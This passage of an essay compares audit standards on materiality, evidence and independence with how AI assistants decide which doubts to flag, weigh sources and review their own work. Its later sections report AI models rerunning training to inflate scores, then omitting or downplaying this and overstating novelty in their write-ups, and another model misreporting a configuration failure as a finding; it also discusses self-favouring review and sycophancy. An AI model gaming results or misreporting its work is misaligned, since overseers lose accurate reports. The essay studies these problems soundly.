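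Suppose an assistant gives a year that has a 20% chance of being wrong and a dose that has a 2% chance. In invented units, a wrong year does 1 unit of harm, a wrong dose does 1,000, and flagging a doubt does 2. The expected harm from the year is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which is less than the harm from a flag, so the assistant leaves the doubt out. The expected harm from the dose is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so the assistant should flag it, even though the dose is ten times less likely to be wrong.

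*L* covers only the harm the flag can prevent. Suppose the syrup comes in two strengths, one twice the other, and the assistant has assumed the weaker one. Telling the parent to check the strength on the label could prevent an overdose. A general remark that AI can make mistakes gives the parent nothing to check, so it prevents much less harm, however dangerous the error would be.

### When the reader has not stated the stakes

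One objection to the comparison with auditing is that auditors, under the IAASB's ISA 320, disregard an error's effect on particular individuals, while an assistant is answering one person, who may have unusual needs. If the parent works in a museum and is about to print the year on a label, a wrong year might do 50 units of harm. The doubt then scores 10 and is worth mentioning, though it would have been left out under a threshold set for the typical reader.

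The objection is right about readers who have explained their purpose. Auditors ignore individual needs because one report has to serve everybody. An assistant doesn't have that constraint, so it should use whatever the reader has told it when deciding which possible errors to mention.

But many readers don't explain their purpose, so the assistant has to consider everyone who might have sent the same message. If 98 out of 100 people who ask about the year are just curious and two will print it, the average harm from a wrong year is just under 2 units. Multiplied by the 20 per cent chance of error, that gives 0.4, which is too little for a flag. A few readers with a lot to lose can also change the result. If one person in 100 would suffer 5,000 units of harm, that raises the average by 50, and the assistant should mention the doubt to everyone.

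Auditors infer what readers care about from the company's circumstances. For example, ISA 320 notes that lenders to a company financed entirely by debt may look more at its assets than at its earnings. An assistant can start from the subject of the question, since an error about medicine or a legal deadline usually matters more than one about a battle. Details of the request also help. A child's exact weight suggests that someone is about to measure out a dose, and a request for a finished letter suggests that the user will send it. The assistant can also consider how hard the user's likely action would be to undo. If these clues conflict, it can make the warning conditional, for instance by telling the user to check the year before printing it. It can also ask what the answer is for, though that takes the user's time too.

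ISA 320 also lets auditors assume that their readers know something about business, study the accounts with reasonable care, and understand that an audit works to a level of materiality. An assistant can't assume as much about its readers. The parent asking about the dose may not know how the assistant chooses which doubts to flag, and may take its silence about the year to mean that it checked. The UK and the Netherlands require auditors to disclose their materiality threshold, though the IAASB and the PCAOB decided against such a requirement (Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2020). An assistant could at least say that it looked for doubts about the dose and did not check the history.

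Stakes can also change during a conversation. Auditors must revise their threshold if they learn something that would have led them to set a different one. If the parent later mentions making a display about medicines for the child's school, the year matters more, and the assistant should go back and mention its doubt about it. To do that, it has to keep track of the doubts it left out, much as an auditor keeps a list of errors that seemed too small to matter when found.

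### Many small doubts

Suppose an assistant writes a timeline with 30 dates, each 98 per cent likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole timeline, the assistant would need to be about 99.8 per cent sure of each date. Auditors apply a similar principle when they set performance materiality, which holds the individual parts to a stricter standard than the whole.

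The rule for flags can go wrong here in the same way as an audit that looks at each £400,000 error separately. Suppose the user is preparing a lesson, and each wrong date would do 20 units of harm. A single date scores 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, which is below the threshold for a flag, so an assistant that judged the dates one at a time would mention none of them. Together they score 12, which easily justifies one flag for the whole timeline. Similarly, under ISA 450, an auditor who finds many immaterial errors may report their number and total effect instead of describing each one.

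The 45 per cent figure depends on the errors being independent. If all 30 dates came from one source and were either all right or all wrong, the chance of any error would be 2 per cent, but an error would leave the user with 30 wrong dates. The expected number of errors is 0.6 in both cases. Under the FRC's text of ISA 450, an auditor who finds an error has to consider whether its cause, such as a valuation method the company used widely, could have produced others. An assistant that finds one wrong date should likewise recheck the others from the same source. Auditors also project from samples. Similarly, if an assistant checks ten of the dates at random and finds one wrong, its best estimate is three wrong dates in the full timeline.

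How much a possible error matters also depends on how the claims fit together. A 45 per cent chance of an error is serious in a 30-step calculation, where one mistake can spoil the result, but may not be worth mentioning in a list of 30 unrelated pieces of trivia. Errors in amounts are easier to add up than errors in meaning, as ISA 450 recognises, but auditors must still consider errors in meaning together, for instance when several affect a reader's understanding of the same matter.

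### How thresholds go wrong

The best evidence on loose thresholds comes from confidential inspection records. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019), in *Auditors’ Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, studied the materiality thresholds that the eight largest US audit firms used in 4,284 annual audits of 2,150 clients that the PCAOB inspected between 2005 and 2015. They compared each threshold with the normal range for that kind of client. Auditors who set thresholds near the top of the range tended to work fewer hours, charge lower fees and propose smaller corrections. The loosest thresholds were also associated with more restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published.

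This is an association, and audit teams that set loose thresholds may also cut corners elsewhere. The PCAOB also chooses riskier audits to inspect, so the pattern may not hold for all audits. Even so, the results suggest that a loose threshold is hard to notice at first because the audit costs less and produces fewer objections, and any restatement comes later. Likewise, an assistant with a loose threshold for flagging possible errors would produce answers that look cleaner until someone checked them.

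Auditors can also come to treat percentages as rules. The FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2013) covered 26 audits at the six largest UK firms. At two firms, every audit reviewed used the highest percentage the firm's guidance allowed for overall materiality. At four, all or most used the highest permitted working figure, and the auditors usually didn't explain why. Inspectors found no audit with a lower threshold for a particular item, though the firms did require more detailed work on sensitive matters such as directors' pay.

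Auditors who stayed below the maximum were not always being cautious. Some firms allowed such wide ranges that their auditors stayed below the maximum and still set higher thresholds than auditors at other firms who used the maximum. For a retailer with £5 billion in revenue and £500 million in profit, one firm's guidance permitted any threshold from £15 million to £200 million, depending on the benchmark and percentage.

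Auditors' judgment looks somewhat better in the American records. Choudhary and colleagues found that thresholds did not simply follow the 5 per cent rule, and that the weight auditors gave to income, revenue and assets varied with the client's circumstances. British firms had dealt with most of the criticisms by the time of the FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017). But a lower threshold isn't enough by itself. *FRC Quality Inspections and Materiality Judgment*, a study of listed UK companies from 2017 to 2022, found that auditors lowered their thresholds after an inspection but audit quality did not improve.

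Companies also use materiality to argue that errors they have already found do not matter. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, by Acito, Burks and Johnson, analyses the explanations companies gave in response to 108 letters from the SEC. In about half of the explanations, the error had misstated at least one period's earnings by 23.7 per cent or more. Some of these explanations were reasonable, because almost any error is a large percentage of a profit close to zero. Unusually low or breakeven earnings accounted for about half of the periods in which an error exceeded 5 per cent. But 17 to 26 per cent of the claims of unusually low earnings looked doubtful when compared with other periods, and the SEC challenged none of those claims.

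SEC staff wrote the 1999 bulletin to explain the circumstances in which small errors might matter. In *Assessing Materiality*, Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, described some companies using the same kind of circumstances to argue that large errors did not matter. Others argued that investors ignored the part of the accounts that was wrong, or that other companies had made the same mistake.

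Money helps explain why companies argue that their errors are immaterial. US companies must announce a correction prominently if the error was material to earlier accounts, but can otherwise make it quietly in their next accounts. In *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), the accounting professor Rachel Thompson reports that 45 per cent of the quiet corrections in her sample met at least one test of materiality. Companies with rules that let them take back executives' pay after a material restatement corrected 70.1 per cent of their material errors quietly, compared with 26.8 per cent at companies without such rules.

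Managers who know the threshold can judge how large a misstatement is likely to go unchallenged. According to *Qualitative audit materiality and earnings management* (2013), companies about to miss analysts' profit forecasts were more likely to reduce their reported tax expense when the reduction was below the usual thresholds. In *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper found that corrections that auditors proposed but managers declined to make were linked to material misstatements and to pressure to meet earnings targets.

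Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, conclude from the rate of material restatements that US audit quality seems to have reached historically high levels. But that rate depends on which errors companies and their auditors classify as material. Munter notes that quiet corrections rose from about 35 per cent of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76 per cent in 2020. The total number of restatements also fell every year from 2013 to 2020, which some people credit to better controls and audits. The figures therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from classification.

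All these studies concern people with money or reputations at stake, so they support only a prediction about AI assistants. If training or user ratings favour answers that sound certain, an assistant will have a reason to treat its doubts as immaterial, and it can nearly always justify this by assuming that the user is just curious. As a precaution, the assistant could follow the auditors' order and decide what matters to the reader before looking for doubts. In the syrup case, it would decide that the dose matters before assessing how sure it is of the amount. It could then drop the warning only if it learned something new, such as that the parent has the weaker syrup.

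## Deciding whether there is enough evidence

After deciding that a drug dose matters more than a date, an assistant still has to judge whether it has enough evidence to state the dose without a warning. Auditors make the same judgment about every important figure in a company's accounts. Their standards rank evidence by its likely reliability, and a simple formula relates the level of risk to the amount of checking needed.

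### How auditors rank evidence

The international standard on evidence is ISA 500, which New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) has reissued with a few local changes marked in the text. XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026) and, for companies listed in the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 1105* rank the reliability of evidence in nearly the same way. Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, if the auditor obtained it directly, and if it is an original rather than a copy. Evidence from inside the company is more reliable if the company has good controls over it. Under ISA 500, documents are also more reliable than spoken statements, so minutes written during a meeting outrank a director's later account of it.

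In the workshop audit, the owner's word about the delivery date is the least reliable evidence, followed by the workshop's own delivery note and then a reply the haulage firm sends straight to the auditor. A scan of the haulage firm's receipt, emailed by the owner, is harder to rank because it came from outside but passed through the owner's hands. For electronic documents like this, AS 1105 requires the auditor to find out how the company received and stored the document, and then test either whether the company altered it or whether its controls would have prevented that.

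Asking managers is never enough by itself under AS 1105, and ordinarily not enough under ISA 500. The person who answers often prepared the figures, and even if they are honest, they will repeat any mistake they haven't noticed. A manager may admit to an error when asked, but a reassuring answer can't establish that there is none.

These rankings have exceptions. For instance, the XRB's text warns that an independent source may know little about the matter. Evidence can also be reliable but irrelevant. If the auditor suspects that the workshop has left some debts out of its accounts, checking the recorded debts won't help. It is better to look at payments made after the year end and at suppliers' unpaid invoices. Similarly, an assistant can check that every sentence in its answer is true and still omit the one exception that applies to the user.

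When two pieces of evidence conflict, both standards require the auditor to do more work. If the owner says December and the haulage firm says January, the auditor has to resolve the conflict rather than pick the more likely date, and then consider what it means for the rest of the audit. If the workshop's delivery note turns out to be wrong, its other delivery notes become doubtful too. A manager who repeats a claim more forcefully does not trigger this duty, because repetition is not evidence.

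### How much the auditor's tests may miss

ISA 500 defines audit risk in words, but auditors often write it as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. The auditor estimates the first two, chooses a target for the combined risk, and calculates how much detection risk that target allows.

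Suppose the target audit risk is 5 per cent, inherent risk is 80 per cent and control risk is 50 per cent. Detection risk is then 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, so the auditor's tests may miss a material misstatement at most 12.5 per cent of the time. Among 100 similar companies, 80 would make a material error and their own controls would catch 40 of those. The auditor's tests must find at least 35 of the remaining 40 to leave no more than five undetected. If the controls caught nothing, the tests could miss at most 6.25 per cent of material misstatements.

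The 5 per cent is a share of all 100 audits. If the 35 companies with detected errors correct them, all 100 sets of accounts can pass and 5 per cent of those will be wrong. If those companies refuse and their accounts don't pass, 65 sets pass and five of them are wrong, which is 7.7 per cent. In that case, a bank that sees only accounts with a clean opinion faces more risk than the 5 per cent target. So does a user who reads only an assistant's unflagged claims.

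The formula is unreliable if its estimates are poor or if one cause can defeat several safeguards. Tests that catch seven out of eight honest mistakes may catch a much smaller share of frauds, because a dishonest manager can both override the company's controls and forge the documents that the auditor examines.

An assistant's developer could use the same arithmetic. If 10 per cent of an assistant's draft claims about tax are wrong and the developer wants at most 1 per cent to reach users wrong and unflagged, the assistant's checks can miss no more than one wrong claim in ten. Multiplying again for a second safeguard, such as having the assistant reread its draft, could understate the risk, because a misunderstanding of the question could affect the draft, the search for sources and the rereading.

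### What the 2026 draft would change

In August 2026 the IAASB published draft revisions of ISA 500 and two related standards, with comments due by 15 December. It aims to finish the revisions in the last quarter of 2027. They would apply to accounting periods starting about 18 months after approval, so probably from 2029.

*IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), summarises the draft changes. Auditors currently have to "consider" whether information is relevant and reliable. Under the draft, they would have to "evaluate" it and get evidence of its reliability, by testing the controls over it or in some other way. The draft names five attributes of reliable information: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The auditor would decide which ones matter for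 a particular test rather than treat them as a checklist.

The draft also treats information as evidence only once the auditor has applied a procedure to it. Board papers from the AUASB (2026) call this an "input-output model". A scanned receipt in the auditor's inbox is an input, and it becomes evidence after the auditor, for example, compares it with the haulage firm's records. This idea applies well to assistants, which can retrieve a page and cite it without checking anything in it.

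The board has also taken up a question its fraud project left open, and proposes to delete the remaining permission in ISA 200 to accept records as genuine. But it has been cautious about how much authentication to expect. A March 2026 version dropped a sentence telling auditors that they need not consider the authenticity of every document, but the August draft restores that reassurance.

The most disputed change is in ISA 330, the standard on how auditors respond to risks. Auditors must currently test every material class of transactions directly, however low they think the risk is. The draft would remove this requirement and let auditors rely on tests of the company's controls alone for some lower-risk items. AUASB staff objected that risk assessments can be wrong and controls can fail, and noted that US standards keep the requirement.

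Suppose an auditor aims for an audit risk of 5 per cent and puts inherent risk at 20 per cent and control risk at 25 per cent. The product of those two estimates is already 5 per cent, so under the audit risk formula the auditor needs no direct tests. If inherent risk is really 80 per cent, the true audit risk is 20 per cent. A minimum amount of direct testing protects against that kind of mistake. An assistant that skips checks whenever it is confident can make the same mistake, so it may be worth having it check some high-stakes claims regardless of its confidence.

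### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2020 after €1.9 billion of cash on its books could not be verified, The Independent reported. Its auditor was EY, one of the Big Four accounting firms. Wirecard had said that a trustee was holding large sums for it in escrow accounts.

According to Fortune (2020), which cites the *Financial Times*, EY relied between 2016 and 2018 on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and the trustee to verify money at OCBC Bank in Singapore. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever held an escrow account there.

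The trustee was a small Singapore firm called Citadelle. The Singapore Police Force's *Two individuals convicted and sentenced for falsification of accounts* (2026) describes 13 letters, issued between March 2016 and April 2018, in which Citadelle's director falsely told Wirecard, its subsidiaries and its auditors that the firm held about €1.1 billion. A court convicted the director in September 2025 and sentenced him to ten years in prison in January 2026. The Star's *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (2026) reports that a British man who abetted him received six and a half years.

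These letters looked fairly strong by the auditors' rules of thumb, since they were written documents from outside the company. But the money was supposed to be in a bank, and a trustee's letter about a bank account is indirect evidence. If EY had asked the bank, OCBC, directly and received a truthful reply, it would have learned that the account did not exist. Even if OCBC had refused to answer, EY would have known that it still lacked the best evidence.

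EY also had a warning in 2016. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) describes a reply from Citadelle that did not support the reported balance. When EY asked about it, Wirecard's head of accounting said the reply covered only "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow. Citadelle emailed Wirecard the same day to confirm €150 million. The account draws on emails and on testimony by a former Wirecard manager, who also told the court that he had forged bank statements in later years.

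Under ISA 500 and AS 1105, conflicting replies call for further work to resolve the conflict. In this case the company under audit gave the explanation and received the corrected reply, so neither was a substitute for asking the bank.

Germany's audit regulator, APAS, fined EY €500,000 for breaching its professional duties in its audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018. It also barred the firm from taking on new listed companies as clients for two years. The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023) adds that the regulator fined five current and former employees and did not formally decide whether EY had acted with intent or negligence.

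The case is still before the German courts. In October 2026 the country's highest civil court ruled a joint test case against EY inadmissible, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026), and investors' lawyers want to resume their separate lawsuits. Wirecard's former chief executive denies fraud, and *WDH/Wirecard* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the expected date of the verdict in the Munich criminal trial.

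### Ranking an assistant's evidence

The ranking below runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest in ordinary cases. It is based on an analogy with the auditing rules, because no standard ranks the evidence behind an assistant's answer.

| Evidence for a claim | Nearest equivalent in an audit | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recall from training | A manager's answer to a question | The fact may be outdated or garbled, and there is no document to inspect |
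| One retrieved page | A document from one outside party | Its author may be mistaken or have something to sell |
| Several independent pages | Consistent evidence from different sources | The pages may share an origin that nobody has noticed |
| A primary document, such as a statute or a drug label | An original document | The assistant may misread it or find an old version |
| A calculation or test actually run | The auditor's own recalculation | It covers only the question and the data that went into it |

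Which evidence is strongest depends on the claim. Suppose the workshop's owner pays tax at 20 per cent and wants to deduct the cost of a £24,000 van. The assistant can calculate that the deduction would save £4,800. The calculation is excellent evidence for that figure, but it doesn't show that the tax rules allow the deduction. To establish that, the assistant needs the current rule and, to apply it, details of how the owner will pay for the van.

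How the evidence reached the assistant also matters. If the owner pastes in a paragraph and says it is from the tax office's website, the text is like the scanned receipt in the workshop audit. It may well be accurate, but the owner could have shortened it or copied last year's version. If the assistant has web access, it can open the page itself. Otherwise, it should base its answer on the pasted text and say so.

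Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, explain how a check can succeed and still mislead. They separate the claim in a text from what the software runs, such as a script or a formal version of a theorem. The software can be completely reliable about what it ran, even if what it ran differs from the claim. For example, a program may test an equation for one pair of numbers when the claim covers all numbers. In statistics, a script may leave out some of the data that the paper describes.

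One of their remedies is to change a condition that should affect the result and run the check again. In the van example, the assistant could change the payment method from purchase to lease. If a lease should change the deduction but the result stays at £4,800, the script never used the payment method, and its output can't show whether the answer is right for this owner.

### Why ten copies count as one source

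For an AI assistant, as in an audit, more evidence doesn't make up for poor quality. Suppose a manufacturer announces that its new electric van can travel 300 miles on one charge, and the assistant finds the figure on ten news sites. If all ten copied the manufacturer's press release, they count as one source, because they would have printed the same figure whether or not it was true.

Suppose the assistant starts with a 25 per cent chance that the figure is wrong. A reviewer who tests the van independently would confirm a true figure 90 per cent of the time and a false one 30 per cent of the time. Each confirmation therefore triples the odds that the figure is right.

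One independent confirmation lowers the chance that the figure is wrong from 25 to 10 per cent, and three lower it to about 1.2 per cent. But if two of the three reviewers copied the first, the chance stays at 10 per cent, and an assistant that counted the copies as separate tests would understate it about eightfold.

Pages copied from a press release often share identical phrases, a quotation from an executive or a misprint, or link back to the release. If the assistant can't tell whether its pages are independent, it is safer to count them as one source and look for someone who measured the range.

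Agreement between documents from the same company has the same weakness. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers in FinTech*, describe a system that compares the same figure across financial documents and raises an alert if the versions differ by more than a set percentage. They compare this to auditors' use of corroborating evidence. The check should catch typing errors. But if the revenue figures in a written report and a spreadsheet both come from the company's own records, they will match even if the records are false.

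One AI model's agreement with another can't always count as a second source either. Eigner and his co-authors point out that two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree about it. Even independently written programs are known to fail in related ways.

### Citations that do not support the claim

AI research assistants usually attach links to their answers, but studies in 2025 found that the linked documents often did not support the claims. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu and colleagues (2025) put 800 medical questions to seven models, split the answers into single statements and compared each with the cited sources. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support between 50 and 90 per cent of answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements lacked support.

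An unsupported statement may still be true. The model may have recalled a correct fact from training and then attached a page that doesn't contain it. But the link makes recall, the weakest evidence in the table, look like evidence from a document.

Longer research doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit et al., 2025) tested AI search engines and "deep research" systems, which read many pages before writing a report. Depending on the system, 40 to 80 per cent of citations supported the statements attached to them. These figures show that a link is poor evidence that anyone checked the claim. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so current assistants may make such errors more or less often.

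In other cases the source doesn't exist. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a review of its welfare compliance system, for which it had agreed to pay Deloitte, another Big Four firm, about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that don't exist. In October the department published a corrected version, which removed those references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model for part of the work. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

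The recommendations may have been sound, but the references were meant to let readers check the reasoning, and some of the cited works did not exist. Checking that each source exists would have caught those. It would not catch the more common fault that Wu and colleagues measured, where the cited page may exist but not support the claim. To catch that, somebody has to open the page and look for the supporting passage.

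### A record that an outsider could follow

ISA 230, the international standard on audit records, requires auditors to keep a file from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit can understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and how it reached its main conclusions. If the team found information that conflicted with its conclusion on a significant matter, the file must also show how it dealt with the conflict. The team can't rely on a later spoken explanation alone.

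To meet this test, an assistant's record would need to link each important claim to its evidence, naming the page and passage or the calculation and its inputs. It would also need to include any source that disagreed and the reason for setting it aside. In the van example, an accountant who had never seen the conversation should be able to find the tax rule the assistant used and notice if it applied to cars.

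The record would also have to list what the assistant did not check. Under both ISA 500 and AS 1105, auditors may not project results from hand-picked items to the rest. By the same rule, if an assistant checks the three riskiest-looking claims in an answer that contains 20, three successful checks would not be evidence about the other 17. The assistant could report "I checked the tax rule and the price, but not the delivery dates" rather than "I checked the key facts", which would hide what it left unchecked.

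Eigner and his co-authors propose several rules that would make such a record more trustworthy. The list of claims is fixed before checking starts, so that the system can't swap a hard claim for an easier one. The wording has to match the evidence, so a claim is called "proved" only if it has a general proof or an exact certificate, and "checked on examples" if it was tested on a few cases. If a tool is unavailable, the system stops the run and reports the reason. They demonstrate the method on only two mathematical claims, so it is too early to know how many errors it would prevent.

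OpenAI made a disclosure of this kind when it released 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026. According to the same paper, OpenAI stated in the repository that about 42 per cent of the main results had versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and warned that some of the others could have issues. Readers could therefore tell which results still needed a formal check.

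An assistant's record of its own checks is a claim that needs evidence. If the assistant writes the record from memory at the end of a task, it may list a search that it planned but never ran. Software can avoid this by logging every page the assistant opens and every program it runs, then building the record from that log. The full record would be too long for most users, as an audit file would be for most readers of financial accounts. The workshop's owner may need only one sentence about what the assistant left unchecked, with the log available for an accountant to inspect.

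## Guarding against self-review and pressure to agree

An assistant that reports doubts about its own answers always faces the self-review threat that auditors try to avoid. This is a serious objection to using auditors as a model. If their scepticism works only because they are independent of what they check, an assistant could copy all their habits and still miss its own mistakes.

### The five threats and the outside reviewer

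The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants publishes a code of ethics that names five threats to an auditor's objectivity. The table's right-hand column is an analogy and is not in the code.

| Threat | Example in the workshop's audit | Possible counterpart for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor hopes the owner will offer a job | Training rewarded answers that users liked |
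| Self-review | The auditor's firm also valued the timber in the accounts | The assistant judges its own draft |
| Advocacy | The auditor argues the owner's case to the tax office | The assistant writes a persuasive letter, then has to say whether its claims are true |
| Familiarity | The auditor has known the owner for 15 years | The assistant has agreed with the user throughout a long conversation |
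| Intimidation | The owner threatens to hire another firm | The user gets angry and insists |

An auditor who identifies a serious threat has to remove its cause, apply a safeguard or turn down the work. The code is stricter for listed companies. A firm that audits one may not provide it with any other service that might create a self-review threat. For example, the firm can't value a listed manufacturer's timber and then audit the accounts that contain the valuation. An equivalent rule would prohibit an AI assistant from checking its own answers, which it might do thousands of times a day.

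Audits of listed companies also need an engagement quality reviewer, an experienced auditor from outside the audit team and sometimes from outside the firm. A partner who led the audit must normally wait two years before taking this role. The reviewer reads the file on the team's most important judgments, discusses them with the partner in charge, and considers whether the evidence supports them. The partner cannot date the audit report until the reviewer has finished. But the reviewer does not have to gather new evidence, so a forgery in the file that fooled the team may also fool the reviewer.

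An outside reviewer has not sat through the team's discussions and brings different knowledge. Developers of AI assistants can introduce these two differences separately. Having the same model review the work in a fresh conversation removes the earlier discussion but leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. Using a different model may add different knowledge.

### How models judge their own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for bugs in real software and then rate from 0 to 10 how likely each fix was to be correct. Software tests showed which fixes worked. When a model saw its own fixes in a new conversation, as material from a user, it would rate a working fix above a broken one about 99 times in 100. That fell to 92 times in 100 when the model rated a fix in the reply after the one that contained it, and to 89 when it did so in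 the same reply.

GPT-5 rated its own broken fixes noticeably higher in the original conversation than in a new one. The difference was smaller for working fixes. A model that checks its answer as it writes is therefore most lenient about wrong answers, the ones that most need a flag.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself. The bias was strongest when the model had actually just written the code, and it shrank or disappeared when Khullar and colleagues put someone else's code in the same place in the conversation. A developer who tests self-checking on ready-made examples may therefore see better results than users will. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably help. The study tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the size of the bias may be different now.

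A model may also favour its own work when comparing it with someone else's. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of six recent models on tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model is sometimes right to prefer its own answer, but in these cases the human work was better.

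A model may overrate its own bad chart because it can't tell good charts from bad ones, rather than because it favours its own work. Researchers can test for this by having it rate an equally bad chart from another model. If it rates that chart just as highly, the problem is its ability to judge charts, and a fresh conversation won't help. It needs a better example to compare with, or a person who can tell the difference.

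*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake of this kind that GPT-6 Astra made in a pilot experiment for Epoch. Astra was testing other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

### Doubts that never reach the reader

In October 2026 Epoch found a different fault, which better judgment alone would not fix. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a training method. The results were compared with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, while Fable's achieved no improvement.

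Both models then repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also overstated the novelty of their methods and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

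Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, the models had noted a good reason for doubt and left all or nearly all of it out of the report. This resembles a self-interest threat more than a self-review threat, because the models had a score to improve and a full account would have undermined it. Developers might reduce the problem by rewarding the report separately from the result.

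An outside reviewer who read only the write-ups would have found little to object to, because they weren't directly untrue. The evidence was in the record of training runs. Likewise, a reviewer of Astra's pilot would have needed to know the output limit to see why so many answers were missing.

### When a second check helps

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a model reviews work better in a fresh conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. In the table, the F1 score combines the share of planted errors the model found with the share of its findings that were planted errors.

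| Review | F1 | Planted errors found | Findings that were planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation, the piece alone | 28.6% | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Same conversation, one review | 27.1% | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Fresh conversation, with the original request | 23.8% | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.7% | 22.7% | 21.0% |

The fresh review clearly beat a second look in the same conversation, though the reviews in those two conditions also differed in language. Its small lead over a single review in the same conversation could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper had reported a clear advantage over the single review too. Song then rechecked the records and found that 92 per cent of the findings in one run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that they came from the model unedited, and excluded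 the run.

These results cover one model and one small set of documents, but they give little reason to ask an assistant "are you sure?" repeatedly in the same conversation. Even the best of these reviews found fewer than three in ten of the planted errors. The fresh reviewer also made about two other findings for every planted error it found. Some of those may have been real problems that Song had not planted, but an assistant that passed every finding on to the user would probably give many needless warnings.

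Planted errors are also easier, in one respect, for a fresh reviewer to catch than the model's own mistakes. Song added them after the model had finished writing, so they were not mistakes the model was inclined to make. If a model learned an outdated tax rule in training, a fresh copy has learned it too and will probably approve the same wrong answer.

Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,000 claims are wrong, and a checker catches 70 per cent of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise all 100, 30 remain. If 50 of the errors come from beliefs that a fresh copy of the model shares, the copy can recognise only the other 50. It catches 35 of those, so 65 errors remain. A different model that shares only 20 of the errors would leave 44. Running the fresh copy again could remove at most 15 more, because every copy would miss the shared 50.

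Some models are too similar to check each other's work independently. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research (2026) found that models from some developers, especially Anthropic, make very similar judgments, and that combining models from several developers can improve calibration. But for the owner's van, a weaker model that reads the current tax rule may be a better checker than a stronger one working from memory, because the rule itself is better evidence than recall.

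Following the auditing model, the checker would receive roughly what a quality reviewer would find in the file, which for an assistant means the claim, the sources, the settings and the log of what ran. This material could omit the draft's reasoning and any sign of the answer the user hopes for. This is an inference from the studies above, none of which tested that combination.

The assistant can therefore still check its own work, but the objection limits what a reader can conclude from the result. As with a manager's answers to an auditor, an admission that the assistant never checked the tax rule is useful, but a report of no doubts is much less useful unless the check was done in a fresh conversation, by another model or against a document.

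### Auditors under pressure

An assistant may also reach a sound judgment and then abandon it when the user disagrees without giving a new reason. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Training on people's preferences encourages it, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

Researchers have tested how pressure from bosses and clients affects auditors, and Wang (2026) reviews this work in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* In experiments by Todd DeZoort and Alan Lord, auditors were more likely to break professional norms after an improper instruction from a manager or partner, and more willing to approve a materially misstated balance when a superior told them to. Pressure from peers had no significant effect on that decision, though other research links it to auditors under-reporting the hours they work.

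Clients can also influence auditors' judgements, though not always in the direction they want. In one experiment, client pressure reduced the size of the corrections that auditors proposed. In another, auditors who felt closer to the client proposed smaller corrections, but excessive pressure led some to propose larger ones. A more recent working paper found that intimidation by a client increased sceptical thinking. Career worries have also had mixed effects. In one study, they made auditors more conservative about important clients.

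Outside reviewers also feel pressure to conform. In a 2026 experiment that Wang cites, engagement quality reviewers made more cautious judgments when put in a situation designed to increase that pressure.

### Models in the auditor's position

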